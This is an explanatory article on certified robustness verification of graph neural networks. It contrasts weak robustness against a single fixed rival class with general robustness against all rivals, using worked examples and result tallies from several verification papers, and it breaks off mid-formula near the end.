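# Weak and general robustness in certified verification of neural networks

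## What does a robustness proof for a neural network say?

A robustness proof for a neural network shows mathematically that no change to an input, within a stated set of changes, alters the network's answer. Computer scientists began to look for such proofs after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a trained network's answer. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers proposed a defence, showed that it held against the known attacks, and then saw stronger attacks weaken it. Testing can't rule this out, because an untried attack may succeed even after a thousand others have failed. A proof covers every change in the stated set, including those nobody has thought of, but no changes outside it.

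### Scores, margins and counterexamples

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing one number per class, the class's score. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. (Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, but softmax keeps the order of the scores, so a proof can ignore it.)

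Suppose a network sorts scientific papers by topic and gives one paper scores of 4.1 for databases, 2.6 for theory and 0.3 for robotics. It predicts databases, and the other two topics are rival classes. The margin over a rival is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, so here it is 1.5 over theory and 3.8 over robotics. If a small change to the input makes the scores 3.0, 3.2 and 0.5, the margin of databases over theory falls to −0.2 and the network predicts theory instead.

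Local robustness is the claim that this cannot happen around one given input. Write x for the input, f(x) for the class that the network predicts, and Q(x) for the perturbation space, meaning the set of all changed inputs that the proof covers. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ in Q(x), f(x′) = f(x).

The claim covers every permitted input, so a single permitted input on which the prediction differs disproves it. Such an input is called a counterexample. For images, Q(x) is usually a ball, meaning all inputs within some small distance of x.

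The same claim can be stated in terms of margins, and verifiers mostly use that form. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the worst-case margin over a rival class as the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation space. If this is positive, no perturbation in that space makes the network choose the rival. A proof may establish this for one rival class fixed in advance (weak robustness) or for every rival class (general robustness).

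### Networks that read graphs

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges. Cora, a standard test dataset, is a graph of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citations. Each paper has 1,433 numerical attributes and belongs to one of seven classes. A graph neural network uses both the attributes and the edges by repeatedly passing values between neighbouring nodes.

One round of this is a layer. In the version that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, set out to verify, a layer turns the current values h(v) of a node v into new values h′(v):

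h′(v) = ReLU( W₁ · h(v) + W₂ · aggr{ h(u) : u ∈ N(v) } + b )

N(v) is the set of nodes with an edge into v. W₁ and W₂ are sets of weights learned in training, one for the node's own values and one for those from its neighbours, and b is the bias, a learned constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The aggregation function, aggr, combines the neighbours' values into one value per attribute, however many neighbours there are. It is usually the sum, the maximum or the mean.

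Take a node with three neighbours whose values are 2, 3 and 7.

| Aggregation | All three neighbours | Edge from 7 deleted | Edge from 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Max | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Mean | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |

Give the node itself the value 4, and set W₁ = 1, W₂ = −0.5 and b = 1. With sum, the layer computes 4 − 6 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. With max the result is 1.5, and with mean it is 3. So the same neighbourhood and the same weights yield three different outputs, and a deleted edge moves each of them differently. (If a node has no neighbours left, the usual convention sets the aggregate to 0.)

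After one layer, a node's values depend on its immediate neighbours, after two layers on their neighbours as well, and after K layers on every node up to K steps away. This makes graphs hard to defend, because an attacker can change the predicted topic of a paper without editing the paper itself, by changing a citation two steps away. It also makes verification easier, because the verifier can ignore every node more than K steps from the one being checked.

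The last layer has no ReLU. When the task is to classify a node, such as a paper in Cora or an account in a fraud network, that layer's output at the node is its list of class scores. Other tasks need one answer for a whole graph. The ENZYMES dataset, for instance, has 600 protein graphs in six classes, with an average of about 33 nodes per graph. On ENZYMES, the network of Liu and colleagues adds up the final values of all the nodes and applies one more set of weights to get the scores. Every node can therefore affect the scores, so the verifier has to keep the entire graph.

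### What the attacker may change

A small change to an image is easy to define because every pixel can shift a little, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent. The usual definition for graphs goes back to *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019), which starts from a list of fragile edges. These are the only connections, present or absent, that the attacker may flip. The attacker can only delete edges if the list contains exactly the existing ones, and can only add edges if it contains exactly the missing ones.

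Two budgets then limit how much of the list the attacker may use. The global budget caps flips across the whole graph, and the local budget caps flips at any one node. Hojny and colleagues remark that the exercise is pointless without some such limit, because the perturbed graph could be any graph.

Attributes need their own limits. Liu and colleagues give each attribute of each node a range. In one experiment, on a network that flags fraudulent Amazon accounts, they let only the length of the username vary, between 1 and 10, since anyone can pick a different username. This could change the prediction for 29.1% of the accounts when the network used mean aggregation. Ranges make little sense for yes-or-no attributes, so Zügner and Günnemann (2019) count flips instead, again with a cap per node and a cap overall. Their paper, *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional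 Networks*, was the first to offer such certificates for graph networks.

The proved claim depends on all of these choices. When Liu and colleagues tested robustness to added edges on node-classification datasets, they put one randomly chosen missing edge per node on the fragile list, because long lists greatly slow the verifier. A "robust" verdict from that experiment rules out harm only from those edges, not from the thousands of others that an attacker might add.

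Such a space can be small enough to check in full. If a node has ten incoming edges, all deletable, and the budget is two deletions, the attacker can delete no edges (1 graph), one edge (10 graphs) or two edges (45 graphs), which makes 56 graphs in all. A computer can run the network on each of them, and if the prediction is the same every time, that is a complete proof of robustness within this budget.

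Enumerating every graph quickly becomes impractical. With 100 deletable edges in reach, a budget of five deletions allows 79,375,496 graphs, and a budget of ten allows more than 17 trillion. If there is no limit on deletions, each additional fragile edge doubles the count. If attributes can vary over a continuous range, the space is infinite and enumeration is impossible.

A problem can have a large space and still be easy to solve. Bojchevski and Günnemann studied models whose scores depend linearly on PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each node. With local budgets only, they find the exact worst case efficiently despite the exponential number of graphs. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in all cases as the problem grows. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability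 Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that for the layered networks described above, the problem is NP-complete even for one fixed network and a very simple set of changes.

### Proof by failing to find a counterexample

Since enumeration is out, verifiers turn the question round. They describe a counterexample by a list of constraints: the input lies in the perturbation space, the scores follow from the input by the layer formulas, and some rival scores at least as high as the predicted class. Then they hand the list to a solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy constraints. If the solver finds values, those values are an attack. If it establishes that no values exist, the network is robust at that input. The annual competition for neural network verifiers works the same way round. Its files define counterexamples, and according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026),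 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool proves a property by showing that nothing fits the definition. (Ties are a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues count a rival that draws level as a failure, while Lu and colleagues let the predicted class keep its place.)

An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, always answers "robust" or "not robust" correctly, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes cannot decide. The certificates of Zügner and Günnemann, for example, replace each ReLU with looser constraints that are easier to optimise over. The relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so its smallest margin is a lower bound on the network's true worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, the true margin is positive too, and the proof of robustness is as valid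 as one from an exact verifier. If the bound is negative, the network may or may not be robust. For instance, if the true worst-case margin is 0.4 and the bound is −0.3, the network is robust but the verifier cannot prove it.

Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, ran two incomplete verifiers on the same ENZYMES network, letting each node attribute change by up to 0.005. An older tool proved 37 of 81 graphs robust, and their own proved 45, so at least eight graphs that the older tool had not proved robust were in fact robust. At a perturbation of 0.02, neither tool proved any graph robust, so the network's actual robustness at that level remains unknown.

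Lu and colleagues build an exact verifier out of an incomplete one. They run a quick check that may return "unknown". When it does, they pick one undecided edge and run the check separately on the graphs that have it and the graphs that lack it. Every split settles one more edge, and once all the edges are settled, the check is an ordinary run of the network. In the worst case this still amounts to enumeration, but a good quick check resolves most branches early.

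In practice, even exact verifiers leave some questions open because researchers set time limits. Hojny and colleagues allowed two hours for a graph and half an hour for a node, while Liu and colleagues allowed five minutes for either. Each question, called an instance, consists of a model, an input, a set of permitted changes and a property. It ends in one of three results: robust, not robust, or timed out, which means the verifier found neither a proof nor an attack in the time allowed.

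A "not robust" verdict is easier to check than a "robust" one. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on the counterexample, whereas a "robust" verdict depends on a long computation with rounded numbers. Hojny and colleagues compared several exact methods, using two different solvers, on the same problems at ten budget levels. They left out the instances on which the methods contradicted one another. Judging by their totals, this removed 85 of 6,000 instances on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG, a set of small molecule graphs. The MUTAG share is about 15%, which seems high for methods that are exact in theory.

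The competition has had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the judges could in principle mark both correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs the tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases remain, since many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network itself runs on rounded numbers.

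### Stable and wrong

A robustness proof concerns the class that the network predicts on the unchanged input, whether or not that class is correct. If the prediction is wrong, the proof guarantees that the network makes the same mistake under every permitted change. Brau and colleagues note that certificates in general establish that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless. They add a worse case, in which an attacker alters the input before it reaches the network. The altered input can have a certificate too, and that certificate then protects the attacker's chosen answer.

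This is common enough to show up in published figures. The sum-based Cora network of Liu and colleagues classifies 81.02% of its test papers correctly. The test set is half of the 2,708 papers, so the network gets about 257 of them wrong. In another experiment, with the deletion of one edge allowed, their verifier reached a verdict on all 2,708 papers and proved 2,544 of them robust, leaving 164. Even if every one of those 164 were a misclassified test paper, at least 93 papers would still have a wrong prediction together with a proof of its stability. (This assumes that both figures describe the same trained network, and the proofs in question cover a single rival class.)

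Researchers can include correctness in a robustness guarantee when they know the true class. Bojchevski and Günnemann use a definition that measures the margin from either the predicted class or the true class. When the margin is measured from the true class, a positive worst-case margin over every other class means that the prediction is both correct and stable. Brau and colleagues instead use certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified. Both methods need labels, which aren't available for the inputs a network classifies in use.

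A prediction can also be wrong because it stays the same when a change to the graph changes the right answer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls this over-robustness. On synthetic graphs, the best possible classifier is known. If the edges carry real information about the classes, this classifier changes its decision, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node has edges. On Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, a standard graph network's median prediction for papers with a single edge held through more than ten changes. No one knows the ideal classifier for real citation data, so the paper only conjectures that the most stable quarter of those predictions are over-robust. If the conjecture is right, a larger budget in a robustness proof is not always better.

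## What separates weak from general robustness?

Weak robustness compares the predicted class with one rival class, and general robustness compares it with every other class. Everything else can be the same, including the network, the input and the changes the attacker can make.

Write c for the class that the network predicts on the unchanged input x, and s_k(x′) for the score of class k on a changed input x′. As before, Q(x) is the perturbation space. The network is weakly robust at x against a rival k if

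for every x′ in Q(x), s_c(x′) > s_k(x′).

It is generally robust at x if

for every k ≠ c and every x′ in Q(x), s_c(x′) > s_k(x′).

Worst-case margins make the comparison shorter. Let m(k) be the worst-case margin over k. Weak robustness against k means that m(k) is positive. General robustness means that the smallest of all the m(k) is positive. (Researchers who let the predicted class survive a tie write ≥ instead of >, and the relations below stay the same.)

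In work on image classifiers, local robustness normally means robustness against every other class. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which is about verifying deployed networks, adds a final layer that computes the predicted class's margin over each class. The verifier then has to prove a property of all those margins, not just a selected one.

The definition of weak robustness requires the rival class to be fixed in advance. For most inputs, there is some class that no allowed perturbation could make the network predict, so a researcher who could choose the rival after seeing the results could report nearly every input as weakly robust.

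### One weak property per rival

The two "for every" clauses can be swapped, so a verifier can check the rival classes one at a time. General robustness is therefore a conjunction of weak properties, one per rival. A network with C classes has C − 1 such properties, so there are six for Cora and five for ENZYMES.

| Known verdict | What follows |
|---|---|
| General robustness holds | Weak robustness holds against every rival |
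| General robustness fails | Weak robustness fails against at least one rival, but perhaps not against k |
| Weak robustness against k holds | General robustness is still open, unless k is the only rival |
| Weak robustness against k fails | General robustness fails too |

The last row holds because a class that no longer scores higher than k can't be the only class with the highest score, whatever the other classes score.

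Weak and general robustness are the same when there are only two classes, because the prediction can change to only one other class. Each molecule in MUTAG belongs to one of two classes, so any robustness verdict on MUTAG applies to both notions. ENZYMES and Cora have more than two classes, so a reader needs to check which notion a verdict refers to.

Weak proofs combine into a general proof only if they concern the same network, input and perturbation space. Suppose one proof shows that "databases" still scores higher than "theory" under two edge deletions, and another shows that it still scores higher than "robotics" under five. If those are the only rivals, the two proofs together establish general robustness for two deletions, not five. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) applies the same logic to distances. For each rival, its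 incomplete verifier, CROWN, searches for the largest perturbation at which it can still prove that the predicted class wins. The smallest of these is the distance it can guarantee against all rivals. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives the same formula.

The percentages of inputs that are weakly robust against each rival class usually don't determine the percentage that are generally robust. A seven-class network might be weakly robust at 90% of its inputs against each of the six rivals, taken separately. It is then generally robust at 90% of inputs if the same 10% fail against every rival, but at only 40% if no input fails against more than one. If researchers test just one rival per input and find weak robustness at 90% of inputs, general robustness could hold at anywhere from none to 90% of them.

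### A node with three neighbours

For example, a one-layer network with sum aggregation and no bias might score three classes, A, B and C. Its weights turn each node's values into a contribution to the three scores. The node to be classified contributes (3, 0, 0), and its neighbours contribute (8, 0, 0), (8, 2, 6) and (0, 2, 6). These add up to (19, 4, 12), so the network predicts A. The attacker may delete one edge.

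| Neighbour removed | Scores of A, B, C | Margin over B | Margin over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19, 4, 12 | 15 | 7 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 11, 4, 12 | 7 | −1 |
| (8, 2, 6) | 11, 2, 6 | 9 | 5 |
| (0, 2, 6) | 19, 2, 6 | 17 | 13 |

The worst margin over B is 7, so the node is weakly robust against B. The worst margin over C is −1, so it is not generally robust. One deletion changes the prediction from A to C, and a verifier that compares only A and B will correctly answer "robust". (With max or mean in place of sum, A would keep its lead over both rivals.)

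The first two neighbours each give A 8 points. But the second also supplies half of C's score, so removing it lowers C's score almost as much as A's. The dangerous edge is the one from the neighbour that supports only A.

A larger budget doesn't expose the problem if B is the only rival tested. Even with unlimited deletions, an attacker can reduce A's margin over B the most by removing the first two neighbours. That leaves scores of (3, 2, 6), with A still one point ahead of B. A researcher could therefore allow every possible deletion and truthfully report weak robustness against B, even though a single deletion changes the node's prediction.

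### Where the fixed rival came from

When Hojny and colleagues set out their verification problem, they required a positive worst-case margin over every other class. Their experiments tested something less. For each node or graph, they fixed the attack label, meaning the rival class, as

(c + 1) mod C,

where c is the number of the predicted class and the numbering runs from 0 to C − 1. In a seven-class dataset, class 0 faces class 1, class 1 faces class 2, and so on until class 6, which faces class 0. They state the rule without giving a reason for it.

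When Liu and colleagues compared their verifier with the earlier tool from Hojny and colleagues, they noted in a footnote that the tool's one-rival objective gives weaker guarantees than theirs and was used "for tractability reasons". That explanation is plausible for ENZYMES, where a single verification problem could take up to two hours and general robustness involves five rivals. It is less convincing for the other datasets. Hojny and colleagues solved their Cora and CiteSeer problems in a fraction of a second, so they could have checked every rival there, and MUTAG had only one rival to check.

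Liu and colleagues called their all-rivals objective "strong". They switched to the one-rival objective for the direct comparison so that both tools were compared on the same problem, then returned to the all-rivals objective when they tested the three aggregation functions.

The names "weak robustness" and "general robustness" come from Lu and colleagues. (Their first author, Chia-Hsuan Lu, also worked on the verifier of Liu and colleagues.) Their formal definition requires the predicted class to hold out against every other class. Their experiments also test weak robustness, which uses a single fixed target class. They number the classes from 1 and choose (c mod C) + 1 as the target, which is the same class that (c + 1) mod C gives when numbering starts from 0. They had a practical reason to include weak robustness, since the tool of Hojny and colleagues supports only that property.

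Weak robustness entered this literature as an experimental setting, and later papers kept it so that they could compare running times. It works well enough for that purpose, because two solvers can be timed on the same question whether or not anyone needs the answer. But the resulting "robust" verdicts can mislead a reader who takes them as evidence about the network. Lu and colleagues' own figures show that the difference between weak and general robustness can be large.

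### The next class number is a poor model of a threat

Class numbers are only names, so Cora's seven topics could just as well have been numbered in a different order.

In the earlier example of the paper on databases, theory is 1.5 points behind and robotics is 3.8 behind. The rival is whichever of the two comes first in the class numbering. The weak property could therefore fail when theory is first and hold when robotics is first, even though the network, the paper and the attacker are the same.

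The rule also leaves most possible mistakes untested. Seven classes allow 42 combinations of a predicted class and a rival, and the rule covers seven of them. With more than two classes, it never tests a confusion in both directions. If it checks whether an attacker can make class 2 lose to class 3, it doesn't check the reverse.

An attacker who wants any wrong answer has no reason to choose a target class by its number. The obvious first choice is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score on the unchanged input, because its score is closest to the top class's. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) searched for adversarial inputs by trying rival labels in descending order of score. It used this order because the runner-up was the most likely to produce a counterexample, and the solver usually found a counterexample faster than it could rule one out.

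Their results on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, give some support to this order. In eight of the ten groups of similar images they examined, they found for each of the nine wrong digits an adversarial image on which it scored higher than the right one. In the other two groups, they found such images for every wrong digit except the one with the lowest score. A rule that selected that digit would have missed the failures for the other eight.

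Testing only the runner-up can miss a successful attack, though. Suppose a node contributes (4, 3, 5) to the scores of A, B and C, and its only neighbour contributes (6, 5, 0). The scores are (10, 8, 5), so A wins and B is the runner-up. If an attacker deletes the edge, the scores become (4, 3, 5). A still beats B, but C moves from third to first. The starting scores show how far behind each rival is, but not how much of A's lead depends on edges the attacker can remove.

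In the three-neighbour example, by contrast, the runner-up is C, so testing it would have exposed the failure. If A, B and C are numbered in alphabetical order, the next-number rule picks B as the rival, and the test misses the failure.

Sometimes there is a good reason to single out one rival. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must never mistake a green light for red or a red light for green, though mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. Here a weak property whose rival is chosen for the consequences of the mistake is close to what an engineer would want to prove. The next-number rule could easily choose a different rival. If the classes are numbered in the order red, green, yellow, the rule tests green against yellow instead of red.

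### The older name: targeted robustness

Gopinath and colleagues called robustness against a single wrong label "targeted robustness", by analogy with targeted attacks, which try to make a network give one particular wrong answer. They checked it over a region built from a cluster of examples that share a correct label, rather than around a single input. The solver looked for any point in the region where a chosen wrong label scored at least as high as the correct one. If no such point existed for any wrong label, the region was safe.

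They also tried this on one of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "weak left" or "strong right", so each region has four rival labels. With 12 hours per region, they proved 18 of the 40 densest regions safe against all four rivals. They proved another nine safe against some rivals, but the solver ran out of time on the rest. Those nine regions are weakly robust against specific rivals, and their general robustness is unknown.

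Later works kept the idea. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes targeted robustness as a relaxed condition that is still useful when resources are limited. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) says that a positive worst-case margin verifies robustness for the one adversarial class in the calculation.

Some papers define robustness against a single rival label by the network's final answer instead of by a margin. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), targeted robustness for a label means that the network assigns that label to no input in the region. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) similarly defines targeted safety as the absence of adversarial examples that the network assigns to the target class.

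A requirement that no attack make the network answer B is slightly easier to satisfy than weak robustness against B. Suppose an attack on an input of class A produces scores of 5 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. Weak robustness against B fails because B has overtaken A, but the network answers C. Gopinath and colleagues note that an input satisfying their solver's constraints may not be one that the network assigns to the target label. Anyone who cares about one specific wrong answer can check for it by running the network on the counterexample and seeing which class scores highest.

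The two versions of the one-rival property can differ for a single rival, but requiring either version for every rival gives general robustness. If the network never outputs B, C or any other rival, it always outputs A, so A has the highest score throughout.

### Other meanings of the same words

"Weak robustness" doesn't seem to be an established technical term outside the work of Lu and colleagues. More often, the phrase just describes a network that is easy to fool. Liu and colleagues, for example, report that some of their networks showed "quite weak robustness", meaning that small budgets were enough for successful attacks. In the technical sense, a network can be weakly robust at an input and still keep the score of its predicted class far above that of the chosen rival.

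"General" is just as ambiguous. In *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues use it to describe a method that works for many kinds of network and several ways of measuring a perturbation. Their verifier also compares the true class with every other class, but "general" in the title doesn't refer to that.

"Targeted" has a second meaning in research on graphs. Hojny and colleagues use it for attacks on the prediction at a single node rather than at a group of nodes. Such an attack may aim for any wrong class.

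The tables in these papers also use the labels "robust instances" and "all instances" to show which test cases went into a row of results, not how many rivals each proof covered. In an experiment on weak robustness, an instance counts as robust when the verifier has proved the weak property for it.

### Where the two notions sit among other definitions

Robustness claims differ in strength in other ways besides the number of rivals. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness that researchers use when training and verifying image classifiers. All four concern inputs within a distance ε of a given image.

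| Definition | What must hold for every input within ε |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The true class has a probability of at least η |
| Standard robustness | The output moves by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output moves by at most L times the distance that the input moved |

Classification robustness is the all-rivals property measured from the true class, so it requires the prediction to be correct as well as stable.

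If η is above 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because the probabilities add up to 1 and no other class can have as much. This can fail when η is below 0.5. With η = 0.4, for example, the true class could have a probability of 0.42 and lose to a rival with 0.45. Classification robustness in turn implies weak robustness against any single rival. Researchers introduced strong classification robustness for training, because the usual training methods can't directly optimise the condition that the true class has the highest score. "Strong" is more demanding here than in Liu and colleagues' paper, where it refers to the all-rivals objective.

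Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, since the output changes by at most L times as much as the input. The converse is false because standard robustness allows the output to jump by the full δ after a tiny change to the input, which Lipschitz robustness forbids.

Casadio and colleagues find that definitions based on the predicted class are neither always stronger nor always weaker than those based on the size of the change in output. They consider an image that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has barely changed. If a small change instead raises the confidence to 91%, the output changes a lot but the answer is still 7.

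Their experiments show how much the definitions can differ. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing with a penalty for violating Lipschitz robustness, then ran a verifier on 200 test images. The network satisfied standard robustness on all of them, classification robustness on 34%, and Lipschitz robustness on none. The tolerance δ was 10, on scores that could range from −100 to 100, so two classes with fairly close scores could swap order without violating standard robustness. Still, the penalty greatly improved classification robustness, which a network with ordinary training satisfied on only 1.5% of the images.

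A bound on how far the scores can move also establishes robustness if the starting margin is large enough. If no score can move by more than δ, the predicted class can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. For the paper on databases, the databases score exceeds the theory score by 1.5 and the robotics score by 3.8. A proof that no score moves by more than 0.7 therefore establishes general robustness, because neither margin can shrink by more than 1.4. With a tolerance of 1, the margins could shrink by up to 2, so the proof establishes weak robustness against robotics but doesn't settle whether theory can overtake databases.

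Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification-based definitions where possible. Some images are ambiguous, and near the boundary between two classes a small change should alter the answer, so requiring that it never change can lead to a contradiction. This objection applies to general robustness at every boundary between the predicted class and a rival, but to weak robustness only at the boundary with the chosen rival. That can make weak robustness more suitable for the traffic light, because an engineer can require that red never scores higher than green without also requiring a definite answer for every light that is hard to tell from yellow.

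## How often does the weak property hold where the general one fails?

Only Lu and colleagues appear to have counted both properties on the same inputs. On their five node-classification datasets, between 14% and 47% of the weakly robust instances were not generally robust.

The verifier, RobLight, checked networks with four layers and sum aggregation on five node datasets. Cora and CiteSeer consist of papers joined by citations, while Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin consist of web pages from university computer science departments, joined by links. In all five, the attacker could delete edges but not add them. The budget was 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions, with no tighter limit at any single node. RobLight checked every node at every budget, so Cora's 2,708 papers make 10,832 instances.

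On the two graph datasets, ENZYMES and MUTAG, the attacker could add or delete an edge between any two nodes. The global budget was 1, 2 or 5, and the local budget also varied, giving six combinations.

| Dataset | Classes | Weakly robust, of solved | Generally robust, of solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 9,132 of 10,812 (84%) | 6,824 of 10,826 (63%) |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 11,930 of 13,222 (90%) | 10,216 of 13,228 (77%) |
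| Cornell | 5 | 413 of 732 (56%) | 327 of 732 (45%) |
| Texas | 5 | 578 of 731 (79%) | 305 of 732 (42%) |
| Wisconsin | 5 | 815 of 992 (82%) | 645 of 1,001 (64%) |
| ENZYMES | 6 | 559 of 3,385 (17%) | 160 of 3,556 (4%) |
| MUTAG | 2 | 58 of 1,128 (5%) | 58 of 1,128 (5%) |

These totals come from adding up the tables for individual budgets in the paper's appendix. A summary table in one version of the paper has totals that are mostly close to these, but for Texas it has 601 weakly and 360 generally robust instances instead of 578 and 305. The appendix is probably right, because the results of a separate experiment also imply 305 generally robust instances for Texas. In that experiment, Lu and colleagues computed each node's robustness radius, the largest number of deletions that it withstands against all rivals.

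The comparison only makes sense if both columns describe the same trained networks. Lu and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but they imply it by comparing run times on instances that are "both weakly and generally robust". The MUTAG results also support it. The two properties coincide on MUTAG, so a single network must give the same count for both, and the counts do match at all six budget combinations (53, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0). Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to match at all six.

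### Bounding the gap despite timeouts

RobLight had a time limit of five minutes per node and ten per graph, and it timed out on some instances. For most datasets, we can therefore calculate only a range for the number of instances that are weakly but not generally robust.

On Cora, between 2,302 and 2,328 instances are weakly robust but not generally robust. RobLight proved weak robustness for 9,132 instances and timed out on 20, so between 9,132 and 9,152 are weakly robust. It proved general robustness for 6,824 and timed out on 6, so between 6,824 and 6,830 are generally robust. Since general robustness implies weak robustness, the number of instances with only the weak property is the difference between these counts, which is at least 9,132 − 6,830 and at most 9,152 − 6,824.

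ENZYMES has many more timeouts, 215 for the weak property and 44 for the general one. The same subtraction on its totals gives a range of 355 to 614, but the minimum is too low because some budget combinations contribute negative values, and a gap can't be negative. For example, with a global budget of 5 and a local budget of 1, RobLight proved weak robustness for only 6 graphs, while up to 16 might be generally robust (3 proofs and 13 timeouts), which gives a lower bound of −10. Calculating the lower bound for each combination, replacing negative values with zero, and adding the results raises the minimum to 386.

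| Dataset | Weakly but not generally robust | Share of weakly robust instances |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,302 to 2,328 | 25% |
| CiteSeer | 1,694 to 1,740 | 14–15% |
| Cornell | 86 | 21% |
| Texas | 273 or 274 | 47% |
| Wisconsin | 167 to 182 | 20–22% |
| ENZYMES | 386 to 614 | 65–79% |
| MUTAG | 0 | 0% |

So the timeouts hardly matter on the node datasets. On Texas, almost half of the weakly robust predictions can still change.

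The last column measures how often a weak proof is falsely reassuring. A different measure is the share of vulnerable instances that the weak test catches. An instance is vulnerable if some permitted attack changes its prediction. On Cora, the weak property failed on about 1,700 of the roughly 4,000 vulnerable instances, so the weak test caught 42% of them. It caught 36% on Texas, about half on Wisconsin and 79% on Cornell.

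On ENZYMES, most weakly robust instances are vulnerable, yet the weak test detects more than 80% of all vulnerable instances. This is because nearly every ENZYMES graph is vulnerable, and most also fail against the chosen rival class. The few that pass the weak test are mostly graphs on which a different class can overtake the predicted one.

### The number of classes explains little

There can be no gap with two classes. Beyond that, the number of classes doesn't predict the size of the gap in these results, even though a test against one rival leaves more rivals unchecked when there are more classes. Cora has the most classes, but its gap is proportionally about half that of Texas. CiteSeer and ENZYMES both have six classes, but they have the smallest and largest gaps of the datasets with more than two classes.

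The three sets of web pages make the best comparison because they each have five classes and 1,703 attributes per page, and they are similar in size (183, 183 and 251 pages). Yet 47% of weakly robust instances are vulnerable on Texas, compared with about 21% on the other two.

The identity of the next class may matter more. Suppose a network rarely predicts class 4, perhaps because its training data had few examples. Every node predicted as class 3 is then compared with a class the network was unlikely to choose anyway, so the weak property holds almost automatically. If class 3 is also the most common prediction, these nodes can account for most of the dataset's total. This may explain the Texas result, but it is only a guess because Lu and colleagues don't break down their counts by predicted class.

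The weak test catches more vulnerable instances than it would if each had only one dangerous rival, equally likely to be any of the other classes. On Cora, it would then catch a sixth of them, or 17%, but it actually catches 42%. One likely reason is that an attack often removes neighbours that support the predicted class, which lowers its lead over several rivals at once. The test then has a good chance of detecting the vulnerability whichever rival it checks. It's also possible that the next class on Cora happens to be dangerous more often than a randomly chosen rival would be.

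### Larger budgets widen the gap, up to a point

The totals above count each node once per budget, so they can include the same node up to four times. To avoid this, the table gives the number of nodes that are weakly but not generally robust at each budget, with their share of the weakly robust nodes in brackets.

| Dataset | 1 deletion | 2 deletions | 5 deletions | 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
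| Cora | 388 (15%) | 557 (24%) | 690 (32%) | 667–693 (31–32%) |
| CiteSeer | 316 (10%) | 429 (14%) | 483 (16%) | 466–512 (16–18%) |
| Cornell | 27 (20%) | 28 (26%) | 17 (20%) | 14 (17%) |
| Texas | 57 (35%) | 71 (49%) | 73 (54%) | 72–73 (54%) |
| Wisconsin | 39 (17%) | 45 (21%) | 45 (23%) | 38–53 (21–27%) |

RobLight solved every node for budgets of 1, 2 and 5, so those figures are exact. On Cora, a single deletion could change the prediction for 582 papers, and the weak test detected only 194 of them.

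A larger budget can move a node into the gap or out of it. A node enters when an untested rival becomes able to overtake the predicted class while the tested rival still can't, and it leaves when the tested rival becomes able to as well. On Cora, more nodes enter than leave as the budget rises from 1 to 5. On Cornell, the reverse happens between 2 and 5 deletions. The number of generally robust pages falls from 79 to 69 and the number of weakly robust pages from 107 to 86, so the gap shrinks from 28 pages to 17.

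Results on most of the datasets change little between 5 and 10 deletions. These graphs are sparse, with about two incoming edges per node on Cora, so an attacker soon runs out of useful edges to delete. This is consistent with the radius experiment, where an attacker could change the prediction for 1,244 Cora papers. Three deletions or fewer were enough for 1,101 of them, and only ten needed more than five.

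The local budget can have a much larger effect on how often the weak property holds. Hojny and colleagues tested it on ENZYMES with three-layer networks and set each node's local budget to

max(0, d − D + s),

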